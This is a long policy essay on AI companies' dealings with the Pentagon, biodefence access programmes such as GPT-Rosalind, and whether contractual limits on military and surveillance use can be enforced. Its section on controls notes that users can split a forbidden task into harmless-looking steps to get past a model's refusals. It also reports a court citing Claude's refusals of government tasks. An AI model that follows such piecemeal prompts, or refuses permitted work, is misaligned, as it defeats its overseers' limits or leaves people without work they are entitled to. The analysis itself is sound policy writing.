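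Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) names many people and groups that backed the company in court, including former service secretaries, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Their support is weaker evidence for the exclusions than it may seem, because they backed a challenge to the government's punishment of a supplier, and someone could oppose that punishment while thinking that Anthropic should have signed.

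### An unelected company

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replies that Anthropic's exclusions concern broad areas of use, not operational decisions. A supplier that rules out mass surveillance in advance is not choosing which suspects an agency may follow. As evidence that Anthropic wanted more than this, Michael claims that the department would have had to call the company for exceptions, which is disputed. The court found nothing else in the record to suggest that Anthropic sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

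Anthropic's defenders add that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. That was true in February 2026, as Hegseth said, but the argument holds only while other companies are willing to sell. The employees who signed the open letter hoped that all the companies would hold firm together, and wrote that officials were trying to divide them "with fear that the other will give in". If they had succeeded, a few chief executives would have kept the government from using frontier models for something that Congress allows. Their reasons might have been good, but the result would have been hard to describe as one firm's decision about what to sell.

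Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, objects from the other side. She thinks that AI companies stepped in because public institutions had set no clear limits, and that contracts cannot replace laws. OpenAI and the department settled their safeguards hurriedly, in private and without Congress. She also notes that neither company's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. If such surveillance violates a fundamental right, as Anthropic says, it is hard to see why only Americans should have that right. Amodei's best answer is probably that he fears a government turning AI on its own citizens. In an essay published that January, he had called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". This explains where he drew the line, but it offers little protection to foreigners, such as a German whose phone records an American agency buys.

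### A commercial interest in reputation

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reports that Pentagon officials suspected Amodei's statement of 26 February was a signal to Anthropic employees upset about the raid in Venezuela, and to engineers at rival companies who might share their concerns. They felt he could have walked away quietly if that was all he wanted. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations.

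The suspicion is reasonable. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and a reputation for principle helps recruit them. Amodei was plainly thinking about a competitor as well. In a message to staff on 27 February that later leaked, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He apologized for the tone a few days later and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

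Still, if this was marketing, it was very expensive. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million. Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would also have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, and Axios judged that the announcement put more than $60 billion of investors' money at risk. Amodei had also made the same case to Michael privately, in the January emails, before the quarrel became public. Michael also had something to gain, because he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, according to financial disclosures that The Next Web describes.

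## The case for giving vetted biodefence teams special access

Developers have been willing to help government biologists despite the dispute over surveillance and weapons. In 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all offering selected scientists more access than the public gets. The argument for these offers is that people who defend against disease should have the strongest biology models before attackers get anything similar.

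### The argument for a head start

Suppose a new model can do in an afternoon an analysis that takes a good virologist a month. Blocking biology questions for everyone would bring little lasting safety, because other developers will build similar models and some will publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several of these open-weight models and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial". If attackers will eventually have what a frontier developer has today, the developer should give it to defenders now, so that they can build detectors, screening systems and stocks of drugs before then.

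The interval matters a great deal in biology because attackers start with most of the advantages. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about an earlier RAND analysis, identifies only one advantage for defenders, which is that governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better equipment and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. According to the post, AI and cheaper biotechnology could erode this advantage too. Giving defenders early access would make it last longer.

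Biodefence work also has benefits even if nobody attempts an attack, and bulk searches for terrorists have no comparable second use. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) counts natural outbreaks and accidental releases as biological threats alongside deliberate misuse. A system that can spot an engineered virus in sewage can also spot a natural one, so even people who consider bioterrorism very unlikely have a reason to want it.

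### From Buterin's essay to OpenAI's slogan

OpenAI calls this approach "defensive acceleration". The idea goes back at least to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The name comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who published the essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* adds that he was responding to "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin thought that technology was usually good for humanity but that AI might be an exception.

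Buterin offered d/acc as an alternative to giving governments control of AI so that they can protect everyone. In a passage that CryptoSlate quotes, the "d" can stand for "defense, decentralization, democracy and differential". OpenAI has kept the ideas of defence and differential progress but not decentralization. OpenAI alone decides who gets the model in its programme, and several of the recipients are government institutions.

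OpenAI could reply that giving everyone a powerful biology model would be decentralized but hardly defensive, and that seems right. But Buterin also wanted AI itself to be developed cautiously, whereas OpenAI uses his phrase to describe access to a model it had already released. His argument therefore doesn't fully support OpenAI's programme, which needs its own justification.

### Rosalind Biodefense

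In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, drug discovery and medicine. On 29 May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that pays for outside teams to use the model to build defensive tools. Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world can apply. According to OpenAI, the permitted work includes modelling epidemics, detecting them early, screening, and non-pharmaceutical interventions such as masks and cleaner indoor air. Also on 29 May, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied agencies with approved public health or biodefence missions.

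Besides the Livermore and Johns Hopkins laboratories, the early partners include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines. CEPI wants the world to be able to make a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new epidemic threat. It is using GPT-Rosalind towards that goal, including against an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Buntz reports that the World Health Organization declared the outbreak an emergency on 17 May and that no licensed vaccine exists for that strain.

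OpenAI's action plan followed in June. It covers much the same work, and OpenAI promises to measure whether that work helps. The government scheme has conditions like those of OpenAI's other trusted-access programmes and also requires experts to review the model's scientific output. Military scientists may qualify, because the plan lists "defense-science organizations" among the eligible institutions.

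A biodefence team may use GPT-Rosalind only for what OpenAI has approved, which is nearly the opposite of the terms in OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

A footnote to the plan bars users from "designing, planning, optimizing, conducting, or troubleshooting" dangerous gain-of-function research. Broadly, this is research that makes a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible in ways that could seriously harm society. A biodefence laboratory might want to do it to learn, for example, whether a vaccine would still work against a variant that has not yet appeared. The laboratory could not use OpenAI's model to help create that variant. It could presumably use the model to help assess a variant that patients already carry, but the two tasks overlap. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of tools that predict how deadly or transmissible an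 emerging virus is, which vaccine designers need but which someone trying to make the virus worse would need too.

OpenAI defines the banned research by reference to Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in 2025, "or any successor U.S. government framework". If a later president narrowed the definition, a government laboratory could do more with GPT-Rosalind without OpenAI changing its wording. Anthropic's two exclusions for the Pentagon did not change with government policy, which is largely why the Pentagon disliked them.

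### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. According to the official description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to its frontier models, which is a weaker promise. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its own biology models.

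The companies' contribution of up to £200 million is in credits, not cash. They value these credits at their own prices, which are presumably higher than what it costs them to serve the models. The credits also can't pay for technicians or sequencing machines, unlike the public £100 million and a further £65 million that the government set aside for surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens.

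The UK's AI biosecurity lab will be an independent non-profit that works closely with the public-health and animal-health agencies and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for AI-designed drugs. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge, so it is too early to judge its work.

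A lab that depends on donated models needs people who are free to say when a model is unsuitable. The lab's scientific advisory committee could do this, but the government has not yet given details of the committee. The government already has close links with its suppliers. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI before he took charge of Anthropic's international affairs. Such links are a good reason to publish the terms, though they are not evidence of a bad decision.

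### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access in September, after its classifiers had blocked most professional biology. Anthropic also says it has repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported bioweapons work.

Google DeepMind runs what it calls a bioresilience programme with its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that the two claim more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups. DeepMind already gives different users different levels of access to AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version of it on the company's servers, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation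 can download the weights.

### Reading a sample for an unknown pathogen

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a pathogen that nobody suspected, whereas an ordinary diagnostic test looks for one that a doctor already has in mind. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA from a swab or some sewage, and a machine reads them as millions of short fragments. Software compares the fragments with databases of known organisms and sets aside those from humans and familiar microbes. A new virus may be among the fragments that match nothing well.

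AI could help identify proteins that don't resemble known ones. Proteins that do the same job often share patterns even when their sequences look quite different, and a model trained on many proteins can learn those patterns. Google's ProtNLM does this, though Hindustan Times describes it as a tool in the search for antibiotics. A general model such as GPT-Rosalind could then compare the finding with hospital reports, animal diseases and earlier samples, and draft an assessment for an epidemiologist to check.

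Britain already has part of this system. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list metagenomic testing in the National Health Service, for rapid bedside detection, among the successes of its biological security strategy. AI would add to work that laboratories already do.

False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a country sequences 1,000 sewage samples a week and its software wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff will have ten false alarms to investigate every week, or 520 a year, and may wait decades for a real attack. As in the search for terrorists, real cases are so rare that most alarms will be false. The mistakes do less harm here, though, because a false alarm about sewage takes up laboratory time but doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

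A true alarm can greatly reduce the number of people infected by the time the authorities respond. Suppose infections double every 5 days and nothing slows them until the response begins. In 14 days they double 14/5 = 2.8 times, which multiplies them by 2^2.8, or about 7. If the response would otherwise have begun with 70,000 people infected, starting it 14 days earlier means it begins with about 10,000. The factor depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads. It is only about 2.6 if infections double every 10 days, but about 25 if they double every 3 days.

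This calculation covers infections at the start of the response, not the final death toll, which also depends on how well the response works. The benefit also shrinks if officials are slow to act on the warning. If they spend 10 of the 14 days confirming it and arguing about what to do, they gain only 4 days, and the factor falls from 7 to about 1.7.

### Screening DNA orders by function

Biologists routinely buy made-to-order DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins, which works well as long as a dangerous sequence resembles something in the database. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but most commercial screening programs missed their sequences. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*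 says a patch later raised detection to about 97%, though it is an unsigned summary and so fairly weak evidence.

Screening by function is meant to close the gap. The software translates the ordered DNA into the protein it encodes, predicts what that protein would do, and compares this with what known toxins and pathogens do. A language model could then combine the result with information about the customer and write a report for a human reviewer. Fourth Eon works on this kind of screening. Its co-founder Gary Abel says the company is "excited to test" GPT-Rosalind, so it had no results to report at the launch.

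The research that exposed the weakness also illustrates the case for vetting. Microsoft, which took part, withheld some of the data and tools from public release because they could help someone get past the screening. Carter and Butchello report that the company arranged tiered access with a biosecurity organization. Scientists who want to improve the screening can apply for the material.

Better screening software helps only if sellers use it, and American law does not require them to. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and many others signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Congress had not passed such a law by October. A buyer can also spread purchases across several companies so that each order looks harmless. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* notes that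 the pattern appears only when somebody combines the companies' records, which no single company can do. A law and a shared database might well do more good than a stronger model.

### Designing a treatment

Once scientists have sequenced a new virus, a model can predict the shapes of its proteins. Scientists then choose a part of a protein that the virus needs, such as the part that attaches to human cells, and look for a molecule that sticks to it and blocks it. A model can generate and rank thousands of candidates, and a laboratory can make and test the few highest-ranked ones. Those that work go on to animal studies, human trials and manufacture.

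Some results have been measured for the early steps. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had successfully designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen protein, against 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). In February OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory driven by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by about 40%. Buntz calls this OpenAI's most concrete public laboratory result, but points out that the system also relied on robots, access to the scientific literature and people who prepared samples. The saving therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

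OpenAI has also reported that about 2,000 AI agents running on GPT-Rosalind took 32 minutes to analyse existing data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The speed is impressive, but the analysis could still be wrong, and only further experiments will show whether the clues are useful.

All three results come from companies that sell AI models, and none measures how soon a patient would get a drug or vaccine. OpenAI's own action plan calls for measurements that separate "promising demonstrations from validated progress". Neither the plan nor the May announcement reports a detector, screening system or countermeasure that GPT-Rosalind had improved. This is unsurprising for a new programme, but the case for special access therefore still rests mainly on what the models should be able to do.

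### Tracing an agent to its source

After an outbreak, a government will want to know whether it began naturally, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. Investigators compare the pathogen's genome with those of related strains and estimate where it branched off. They then look for changes that are unlikely to have evolved naturally, and for design habits that might point to a particular laboratory. AI could speed up the comparison and find patterns that people would miss. The Commission wants investment in all of this work, including tools that can distinguish natural sequences from AI-generated ones.

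Google DeepMind has built a prototype called SynthID Bio, which hides a watermark in the design of a protein so that the mark survives when a laboratory makes the protein. This would help trace accidents and careless users. It would do much less against a determined attacker, who could choose a tool that adds no watermark. Carter and Butchello point out that users who have downloaded a whole model can also remove its watermarking.

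Tracing could still deter governments with secret weapons programmes, because they have something to lose if others identify them. Guerra says that safeguards on models "won't slow down a sophisticated state", but that early detection and attribution might. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* builds a strategy for the United States around a related idea. An apocalyptic sect, though, might not care about being caught. And a confident but mistaken attribution could start a war, so governments would need much stronger evidence than a model's output before accusing anyone.

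### Laboratories and factories set the pace

OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinics. This matters even if CEPI meets its target of producing a vaccine within 100 days. If infections double every 5 days, they double 20 times in that period, and a single case becomes more than a million. A vaccine that arrived on schedule would come too late to contain such an outbreak unless other measures had slowed it first.

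If AI shortens the vaccine's design from 10 days to 1, and everything else was waiting for the design, the vaccine arrives on day 91 instead of day 100. Those nine days reduce infections by a factor of about 3.5. If the factory would not have been ready before day 100 anyway, the faster design prevents no infections.

Physical biodefence capacity grows slowly. Britain has recently opened a Moderna vaccine plant at Harwell, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2026), and is investing £1 billion in biosecurity laboratories. Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm* reports that the main new centre, in Surrey, will not operate until the financial year 2033–34. The AI models that the Biosecurity Lab receives this year will be long obsolete by then.

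Buntz reports that Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut $356 million from the US office responsible for preparedness and response and eliminate its Hospital Preparedness Program. It would spare work on medical countermeasures and the national stockpile. If Congress agrees, hospitals could be less able to act on any earlier warnings the government gets from AI.

Special access looks most valuable for early warning and DNA screening, where the model's output can lead directly to a decision to test a sample or stop an order. It is less likely to transform vaccine supply, because a better design still has to go through the same trials and factories. These limits are not a good reason to withhold the models.

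### Who gets vetted, and who does the vetting

No check on an institution can rule out that a trusted employee will later misuse the model. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, recommend stricter checks for riskier tools and prefer access through a developer's servers. This lets the developer monitor how people use the model and cut off their access, which it cannot do if it hands over the model's weights.

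A biodefence agency may not want the developer to monitor its use of a model, because its questions could reveal which pathogens worry it and where the country's defences are weak. OpenAI promises both "appropriate monitoring" and strong data protection, but these are in tension. The more sensitive the work, the less the agency will want the developer to see, and the less the developer can do to catch misuse. Having the agency keep the logs and an independent inspector read them might satisfy both aims, although the developer could not act as quickly.

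Vetting also fails if it excludes people who should have access. OpenAI wants partners with the right expertise, governance and safeguards, which favours large, rich institutions. Yet a new disease may first appear somewhere that has none of these. In the Ebola outbreak, the model's help went through CEPI. The developer programme accepts applications from around the world, but OpenAI's offer to governments covers only the United States and "allied partners", and it is unclear whether Congo's health ministry would qualify. Carter and Butchello argue that the criteria should be transparent and consistent, so that responsible researchers in unusual circumstances can get access.

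AI companies currently decide which biodefence teams get special access. Rosalind Biodefense began shortly after Trump postponed an executive order that would have created a government process for reviewing powerful models before release. Buntz writes that OpenAI was therefore "setting its own terms". OpenAI has a commercial interest in whom it chooses, since a laboratory that builds its methods around free access to GPT-Rosalind may later become a paying customer. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals instead. Britain's lab is a partial step in that direction. It should have models from several suppliers, so no one company could shut down all its work, but each still controls access to its own model.

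### How long the head start would last

RAND (2026) published the most detailed independent plan on 18 August. Guerra, its lead author, said on a RAND podcast (RAND, 2026) that the plan is designed for catastrophes at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. It proposes nine measures. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, and a fourth expands checks on weapon-making materials and their buyers. Two detect misuse, by monitoring model use and by sharing warnings between companies and governments. The last three are early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks, which RAND expects to deter attackers as well as limit the damage.

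RAND supports special access for a somewhat different reason from OpenAI's. Its plan lists managed access among the measures that keep dangerous tools from attackers. Guerra also wants legitimate scientists to have "the most powerful tools and data they need", so the two aims are compatible. But RAND does not suggest that giving defenders better models would be enough. It says determined groups with enough resources can get around restrictions, several measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and some will take years to build.

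The argument for defensive acceleration is strongest when frontier models are far ahead of open-weight ones but the gap is closing quickly. If open-weight models are already nearly as good, as Guerra's tests suggest, attackers have little reason to wait. Defenders can also run those models without anyone's permission, so special access gives them only a small advantage. If frontier models are much better, special access helps defenders far more, but the danger from people without it is less immediate. Guerra told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which would leave some time, though she did not say how much. A lead of a few months would be enough to improve a screening program but not to build a national network of sequencing laboratories.

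The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes that datasets, test facilities and experts must be in place before a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) describes the Commission as a privately funded body of former senior policymakers from both parties. It is independent of the developers, although two of the documents it cites on what AI can do for defence are OpenAI announcements. The Commission also argues that agencies need advanced commercial models "to understand what those systems can do", which would be a reason for access even if the head start proved very short. A government that has never used the best biology models will find it hard to judge developers' claims about their dangers and benefits.

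## The case for declining, and whether limits on use can hold

A biology team that uses GPT-Rosalind on OpenAI's servers accepts that the company can monitor its use. Developers can see much less of what happens on a classified network. Some employees, researchers and campaigners conclude that developers should stay out of secret security work, or all security work.

### Who wants developers to decline

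News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports that on 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees sent a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared that Google's models would contribute to autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other harms "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind coordinated the letter. Google reached its agreement with the Pentagon the same week.

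Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who signed the letter, said that management mostly told worried staff to trust it to sign good contracts. She compared supplying AI agents on those terms to "giving up on any kind of control" over a very powerful tool, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. She resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, in which she called the race to deploy such agents in today's society "a terrible idea". A Google director had left in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). In May, DeepMind staff in Britain sought recognition for two unions. They want the American and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI, according to AFP's *Google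 DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

Khlaaf and West (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that, for security reasons, it "may be necessary" to keep military AI and personal data apart from commercial models. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They point out that commercial models may absorb personal data that helps an adversary find targets, and that connecting these models to military systems gives attackers new ways in. A government could still build its own models under this separation.

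Civil-liberties groups mostly stop short of asking AI companies to refuse government access. In a brief of 16 March, the ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic's advocacy of limits on domestic surveillance. The EFF goes further, saying that companies that promise to respect human rights while seeking money from government mass surveillance "just cannot do both". But it mainly wants enforceable laws.

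The strongest case for declining is that a company fully controls only whether it supplies the model, not how an agency then uses it. This holds even if the officials who ask for it have good intentions. An agency that gets a model to translate a bomber's messages can also use it to translate a journalist's. The supplier can forbid this in a contract but cannot see whether the agency complies, and the officials who decide what is lawful may change after the next election. Many of those who decline also do not want to be complicit in killing, but the argument does not depend on that.

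Taken literally, the same reasoning would rule out selling search engines and spreadsheets to the Pentagon. Liguori and her colleagues would presumably answer that a spreadsheet can't read a million messages by itself.

### From terrorism to drugs and deportation

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 213 allowed investigators with a judge's warrant to search a home secretly and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2013, the Administrative Office of the US Courts counted 11,129 requests for such warrants and extensions. Only 51 of them, less than 0.5%, concerned terrorism, while 9,401 concerned drugs.

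Data collected to fight terrorism has spread to other uses in the same way. In 2002 the US government introduced the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System, which it presented as a defence against terrorism. The scheme required men and boys from certain countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, to register, give fingerprints and answer questions. More than 80,000 people registered inside the United States, and the government began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them.

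Neither case involved AI, and neither was a secret abuse. Congress had written Section 213 to cover any crime, judges approved the warrants, and catching drug dealers may be a good use of them. But a company that agrees to help in order to prevent bombings should ask whether it would also have agreed to help with drug searches and deportations, since these could make up most of the use.

The public knows how the use of Section 213 spread because Congress ordered the courts to report the numbers. American agencies publish an inventory of their AI, with more than 3,000 uses reported for 2025. However, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites a report that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from it. If a model bought to find terrorists were used mostly for other purposes, no comparable figures would reveal it.

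### What a developer can see on a classified network

The isolation that protects a classified network also cuts it off from the developer's computers. The Google employees argue that their company could not monitor or limit use there. The Next Web adds that Google would not see the questions, the answers or the decisions officials based on them. Anthropic's experience supports this. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

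A developer can still test a model before delivering it, learn of faults from customer complaints, and change the next version. These points came up when Anthropic challenged its second supply-chain-risk designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The appeals court in Washington upheld the designation anyway in September, reasoning that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

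OpenAI says it can see much more. It runs its models only in the cloud, with its own classifiers, and involves engineers and safety researchers who have security clearances. It says this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits. That is plausible up to a point, because a classifier inside the secret network can flag a request and a cleared employee can read it. But the employee could not tell uncleared colleagues what the request contained, and those colleagues may include the people who decide whether to end the contract.

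Contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit confirm that OpenAI's engineers may work in military commands. They also contain a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but one may appear in those companies' contracts for classified networks, which the government has not yet released.

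Even someone who reads every question and answer often can't tell what the answers are for. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match 500 names to current addresses. The request looks the same whether the list goes to a counterterrorism squad or to officers planning an immigration raid.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI lists three "red lines", or uses it will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Under the narrower contract wording it published, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where none of these requires human control, the clause does not forbid the model from directing the weapon.

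OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published clause dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023 but gives no date for "Department policy". Trump's June order to update that directive could test OpenAI's reading.

On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI published further wording saying that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department understands this to rule out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. The two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it when Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) appeared. OpenAI also says the department "affirmed" that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the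 Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement, but this is not in the clauses OpenAI published.

Critics focus on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The EFF calls them weasel words, because the government has long described its collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports the same complaint from a former Pentagon official. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the department might not regard compiling files on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance" at all. He also doubts that the contract excludes the NSA. Carson has an interest in the matter, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national-security lawyer at the Justice Department, thinks OpenAI can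 settle the question only by releasing the contract.

The laws that the contract cites also permit broad surveillance. One is Executive Order 12333, which governs much American spying abroad. In one programme under that order, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security. The CIA has run bulk programmes that collected Americans' financial records.

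The clause on purchased data is better than its critics say, because it bars monitoring of Americans that agencies now consider legal. But its wording can be read in two ways. If an agency ranked everyone in a city by their phone records, most readers would say it was deliberately monitoring all of them, while a government lawyer could argue that it was monitoring only the few people at the top of the list. Outsiders can't tell which reading the two sides share, and OpenAI may have misunderstood the law. Its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, wrote that the Pentagon has "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale, although the 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the department collecting it.

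Google's terms look weaker, stating that its system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says this wording has no legal weight, because such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the terms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and firing at it.

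### Controls beyond the contract

Vetting works best against outsiders and impostors. The Pentagon decides which of its roughly three million staff may use a model, and most of the uses that worry the Google employees would come from vetted people following orders. A supplier could insist on approving each team, as OpenAI does for biodefence, but that would be slow for a department of that size, and officials have already rejected much lighter conditions.

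Logs record who asked a model for what. They can expose misuse that nobody noticed at the time, and people are less likely to misuse the model if they know someone will read the logs. But on a secret network, the agency normally holds the logs, and an agency that approved a questionable search has little reason to send the evidence to the model's supplier.

Automatic filters can block a request before any harm occurs, but they mainly prevent accidents if the customer can have them changed. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters, whereas Google agreed to adjust its own at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

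Developers also train models to refuse some requests. This training has an advantage over the other controls because it stays in the model even on a network the developer cannot see. But a user can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, and customers press for fewer refusals. Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models for the Pentagon's general platform, while OpenAI at first offered the same ChatGPT the public gets, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

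The Pentagon later sought more from OpenAI. A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes special models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The final text remains secret, but the draft is good evidence of what the department wanted. Refusals can also harm the supplier. When the appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation, it cited occasions on which Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had later resolved the problems.

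OpenAI says it could revoke access to its model by terminating the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the breach. Termination would also end the model's harmless and protective uses, so a company would hesitate to do it over one prohibited search. Companies may also lose the power to revoke access. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that procurement rules in development would require suppliers to grant the government irrevocable rights to lawful use.

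An outside audit would address many of these weaknesses, since an inspector with the right clearances could compare the contract, the logs and what officials did with the answers. The institutes that test models for dangerous abilities do not carry out such audits. Matthew Guariglia of the EFF argues that secrecy keeps AI analysis of Americans' data out of reach of "independent auditors" and of people who might sue. He warns in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) that the public might never learn of an AI system's mistakes or illegal acts. Congressional committees and inspectors general can see secret programmes, but a developer cannot order them to investigate one.

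### Protective and offensive biology

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans agents and toxins only if they are of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but only in amounts which that purpose justifies. The treaty has no inspectors to check a laboratory's purpose or quantities.

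Protective work can closely resemble a weapons programme. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and grown harmless bacteria in it, to learn what a terrorist could do unnoticed. Defence officials also planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test whether the American vaccine protected against it. The government considered all three projects defensive, but some officials had doubts about the bomblet, because Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention separately bans devices designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes.

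If a secret laboratory asked a model how to alter a bacterium so that a vaccine no longer worked, only the programme's plans would show whether the purpose was defensive. The model's developer might not have the clearance to read them. Even if a government sincerely calls a project protective, a rival might take it for a weapons programme and start one of its own.

Individual scientists are a separate risk. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. He had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, and had helped examine the spores early in the investigation. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

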